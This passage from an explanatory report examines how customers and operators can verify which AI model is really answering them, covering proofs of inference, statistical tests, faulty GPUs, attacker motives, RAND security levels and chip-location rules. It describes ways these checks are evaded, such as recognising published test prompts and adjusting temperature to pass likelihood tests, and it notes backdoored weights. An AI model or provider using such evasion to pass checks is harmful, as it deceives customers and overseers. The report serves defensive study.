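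The computing needed for these proofs has fallen quickly. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. That is too much for most chatbot messages but could be reasonable for an important decision.

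FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and does not check random sampling. Solberg notes that each proof covers only one token by default, though an optional setting covers them all. The proof also applies to the integer version of the model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's top choice at every position. A company would therefore have to serve the integer model to get exact proofs for its replies.

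Sable covers whole replies, including random sampling, but its integer arithmetic changes the model. The changed model's top choice of token matched that of the original Qwen2.5-32B at 86.3% of positions. The effect on accuracy may be small, since two other Qwen models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original MMLU scores. Sable's proofs also reveal some information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model. FlashProve is designed to hide the weights.

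Song's system proves random samples of the ordinary calculation, with an allowance for rounding, so it does not need an integer version of the model. This suits its main purpose of catching providers who secretly use a cheaper model. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Limiting this to a tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315. Song explicitly treats small changes to the output as out of scope, so the system would not reliably catch an attacker who changes one important word.

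*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a less compute-intensive method that also checks only part of the calculation. The customer can check the result in about 12 milliseconds, but the method relies on weaker assumptions than a full cryptographic proof.

With any of these systems, the customer has to get the commitment from someone they trust. If an attacker replaces both the model and its published commitment, the proofs will pass. They will also pass if the original weights contain a backdoor.

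### Test prompts and statistical comparison

Sending test prompts takes fewer resources and needs no help from the operator. A customer can compare replies from the service with replies from a trusted copy of the model. Because sampling is random, the customer has to compare the two sets of replies as a whole instead of looking for identical text. *From Models to Services* describes one such method, model equality testing. Using about ten samples per prompt, it detected various kinds of altered model with a median success rate of 77.4%. If the weights are secret, a customer can only compare the service's current replies with its past ones, which may reveal a change but not whether the original model was sound.

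A dishonest provider can also prepare for these tests. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) considers a provider that recognises published test prompts and sends them to the genuine model. An intruder who controls a gateway could do the same. Some statistics are also easy to manipulate. Karvonen and colleagues measured how likely each token in a reply was under the genuine model. Adjusting the temperature of a quantised model brought the average of this measure close to normal, and tests based on it then did little better than chance.

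Operators should still run test prompts regularly on every server, because testing only the service as a whole could miss one altered machine. These tests can expose broad damage, but random prompts are very unlikely to set off a rare hidden trigger. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise companies to verify where a model came from before testing how it behaves.

### Faulty chips that give wrong answers

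Even without an attack or a software bug, faulty hardware can miscalculate without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. ECC doesn't catch a mistake made in a GPU's arithmetic circuits, because the data in memory was correct when the GPU read it.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) collects rates from large training runs. Silent data corruption caused 1.4% of unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s. Google reported that such events occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. These figures include only the errors that someone noticed, and they don't show how often faulty chips cause wrong replies on servers that answer users.

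Researchers study these faults by creating them deliberately. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* simulated faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU for three million simulator-hours, and found that errors could affect several bits at once and could follow how the GPU groups its threads. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected intermittent faults while training models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and found that a fault in one place could noticeably disrupt training. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studies permanent defects, some of which cause errors only under certain operating conditions.

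An operator who finds a wrong result can use several clues to look for the cause:

| Test | If the chip is faulty | If someone altered the model or software |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the weights from a trusted program | Usually correct if the fault is in the arithmetic circuits | Wrong if the weights changed, correct if only the code did |
| Run the same software on another GPU | The error should disappear | The error may remain if the altered software moves too |
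| Reload clean weights and software on the same GPU | The error may return | The error should disappear unless the attacker still has access |
| Compare many wrong replies | Errors probably follow particular operations or numbers | Errors may follow a subject, a customer or a trigger |

None of these clues is conclusive. An intermittent fault can disappear by itself, and an attacker can imitate one by making changes that look random. A Rowhammer attack is especially hard to identify because it exploits weak memory cells, so an engineer who tests the card afterwards may find a genuine defect.

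Hardware faults happen regularly in large fleets, so an operator who sees one mismatch has good reason to suspect a fault or a bug first. The usual response is to restart the server and replace the GPU if the problem returns, but a restart would erase the evidence of an attack. If the operator saved the GPU's memory and the server's logs before restarting, investigators could compare the memory with a clean copy. However, the operator would need to read the memory in a way that an intruder on the host could not falsify.

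## Who could carry out such tampering, and what has been seen in practice

Researchers have changed models' answers through a server's lower layers, but it is unknown whether a criminal, insider or state has done the same to a model in public use. Attackers have put malware into server firmware and broken into GPU clusters, but in the best-documented cases they wanted to destroy data, steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency. Changing a model's answers takes more work and would earn most attackers less, but it would also be harder to notice.

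### What attackers have done

The iLOBleed malware in HPE's management controllers is a clear example of a real server firmware implant. Its operators used it to wipe the servers' disks, which the owners would easily notice. CISA's 2025 listing of the AMI flaw suggests more recent break-ins.

Attacks on GPU clusters have mostly been simpler. In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign it called ShadowRay, which targeted Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work over many machines. Companies had left Ray's control interface open to the internet without a login, and attackers used it to steal passwords and access keys and to install cryptocurrency miners. Ray runs the code it receives, so the attackers could probably have altered a model too, but mining made money immediately and required no knowledge of the models.

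Model weights have also leaked. The US research organisation RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt did alter a public model's answers, but whoever made it needed only access to the configuration.

### Cost and motive

| Attacker | Usual aim | Why they might alter answers | What might deter them |
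|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Ransom, theft or mining | To plant a weakness in code that a model writes | A slow and uncertain payoff |
| Insiders | Money or revenge | They already have access and know the system | Logs, and a short list of suspects |
| Suppliers | Selling their products | A government may pay or force them | Exposure could ruin the business |
| States | Espionage, sabotage or influence | They can spend years on one target | Losing their access, or retaliation |

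RAND asked experts how likely different types of attacker were to succeed in stealing a model's weights from a company with ordinary defences. The experts gave the strongest criminal groups a 60% to 80% chance of success through bribery, and the most capable states more than 80%. If the attacker instead trained someone to get hired by the company, they gave the criminal groups at most a 20% chance and the states more than 80%. These estimates are rough and concern theft rather than tampering, but an employee who would copy the weights for money might also install altered software.

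States can also reuse flaws and tools they already have, so they pay less for each attack than its total cost suggests. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, plans for operations equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

Two older operations show how far states will go to reach a target through its suppliers. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read dozens of countries' secret messages for decades. The attackers behind Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reportedly set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant, and attacked five suppliers first. Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed while showing their operators normal readings, a close precedent for secretly altering a model.

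A state that only wants to slow a rival has cheaper options than such tampering. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports a 2025 study's warning that relatively cheap sabotage could put leading AI data centres out of action for months.

### Why quiet changes are harder than theft

A thief has to read the weights once and get them out of the building. A saboteur can do almost any damage. Someone who wants to change particular answers by editing weights in memory has to do more:

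1. Gain write access to a server while the model is running.
2. Obtain a copy of the model and find a change that produces the desired answer without spoiling others.
3. Find the same weights in memory on every server that might answer the target.
4. Make the change again after each restart, and repeat the search when the company updates the model.
5. Wait for the target to ask a relevant question and act on the answer.

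The attacker controls the last step least. To mislead one official, it may be easier to break into the official's own computer.

However, these obstacles are shrinking. An attacker who has already stolen the weights has what they need for the second step, so theft can make tampering easier. AI also reduces the expertise an attacker needs. runZero's search for BMC flaws relied on language models, and in a proposal, the think tank IFP expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources.

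### What a lack of reports would show

Public cases are a poor guide to how often states attack. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

Altered answers would be especially easy to miss because they look like ordinary model errors. An operator who does not check the weights in memory or recompute replies may have no reason to suspect an attack.

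Suppose that each attack has a chance d of becoming public. If the attacks are independent, the chance that none of k attacks becomes public is

(1 − d)^k

If d were 2% (an invented value), the chance that every attack stayed secret would be 82% for ten attacks but only about 2% for 200. A lack of reports would therefore be fair evidence against widespread tampering, but very weak evidence against a few carefully targeted attacks.

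### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

China has accused NVIDIA of a different kind of interference. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for China under US export limits. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator justified the summons by saying that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

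Neither reason is good evidence about the H20. A proposal for future chips does not show that existing ones have the function, and the quoted statement contains no test result or firmware analysis. *China Investigates NVIDIA's H20 Chips for Surveillance Risks* (Ticong, 2025) reports NVIDIA's reply that its hardware has no backdoors. Outsiders cannot fully verify that denial because most of the firmware is closed. Even if the accusation were true, a function that located a chip or turned it off would not by itself let anyone change a model's answers.

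The dispute has since become mainly about trade. In December 2025 the US allowed NVIDIA to sell China the more powerful H200. Beijing held up purchases for the first months of 2026 and then lifted its import ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. In November 2026 The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* reported that sales were still small, and NVIDIA told investors that it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

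### How a location check would work

The US proposal that China cited, the Chip Security Act, is now close to becoming law. It would require chipmakers to track advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the bill's final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 5 December 2026.

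The act would accept inspections, statements by companies or a signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). For a signal, a server in a known place could send the chip a nonce, which the chip would sign and return. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is therefore no further away than

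distance = 100 × t kilometres

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of it, so it cannot be in Beijing, some 4,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed up the signal. However, a smuggler who extracted the chip's signing key could answer from another machine near the server.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. NVIDIA has not confirmed this, but it has since said that it will require some foreign cloud providers to use NVIDIA's own tracking technology.

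### Whether built-in controls add a weakness

David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. The argument is strong for remote shutdown, because anyone who stole the key that authorises the shutdown command might be able to turn off thousands of GPUs at once, and the owners could not remove the function.

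Even a tool that only reports information can help outsiders. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* describes how Lava found 32 restricted chips through DCGM Exporter, the NVIDIA monitoring program that some operators leave exposed.

The argument for location checks is that they require little new control over the GPU. A data-centre GPU already has a signing key and runs firmware that NVIDIA can update. Signing one more nonce would not let anyone read or change a model. Ticong notes that the act's proposed safeguards also included tamper detection, which could help an owner as well as the government.

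The risk therefore depends on what the control can do. A check that only signs a reply adds little code, while a chip that accepts remote commands gives attackers a valuable new target. The act also directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, so it might lead to more than location checks.

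### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels according to the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main demands on hardware and suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Devices with a root of trust; a check of each program's reputation |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | A record of all network devices; a review of suppliers' security |
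| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Hardware from vetted sources; suppliers with possible access to sensitive material as secure as the company itself |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Source-code audits of all hardware; confidential computing that resists physical attacks |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Hardware made in-house or recommended by highly trusted experts; mathematical verification of key parts |

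RAND called network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap" at level 4. A company probably cannot audit a GPU's firmware without the manufacturer's help, and GPU confidential computing did not yet meet RAND's requirement for physical protection. RAND considered level 5 impossible to reach in 2024.

The levels measure protection against theft and explicitly leave out integrity. Many of the measures, such as regularly comparing software with a clean copy, also protect integrity. But one of RAND's main defences is to limit how much data can leave the servers, which makes theft harder because weights take up so much space but does not stop an intruder from changing a few bytes inside.

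Later work also covers tampering. IFP's proposal, which shares authors with the RAND study, would protect AI systems from malicious modification and sabotage. In a draft, Thiergart and colleagues ask companies to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, checking that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

Such a test could catch a faulty design or a badly configured batch, but it is unlikely to catch a targeted change. If five chips in a delivery of 10,000 are malicious, a random sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of including at least one. A malicious chip in the sample might still pass, because a hidden circuit like HAMLOCK's does nothing until it detects its trigger. According to the draft, someone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection.

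### The Financial Times report on OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. The report cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully meets level 3. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers. It added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

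Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers, according to Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. Ynet notes that the report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

If the rating is right, neither company fully meets the security level below the one at which RAND asks for audits of GPU and network-card code. The companies may still have some protections from the higher levels, because the rating describes their overall security.

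### What official rules require

Much of the official guidance on firmware is voluntary for private companies. The US standards agency NIST published SP 800-234 on 4 May 2026. It adapts 60 of NIST's general security controls to high-performance computers, including those that support AI, according to Cybersecurity News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist*. Private operators have to follow it only if a contract or another rule requires it.

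The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure adequately, but the act itself does not prescribe specific firmware checks.

The US defence act for 2026 requires the government to develop a cybersecurity framework for AI systems, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025). It also requires the Pentagon to complete a separate framework for assessing AI models, including security requirements, by June 2027. These duties fall on the government first and would reach suppliers mainly through contracts.

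Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) claims that a presidential order and a memorandum of June 2026 also call for protection against hardware tampering. But the paper is sales material for a product that Eclypsium says meets those demands, so it is weak evidence of what the order or the memorandum requires.

If the Chip Security Act passes, its location-check requirements will apply to chipmakers. These checks would help to show which country a GPU is in, but not whether someone has changed the model running on it.
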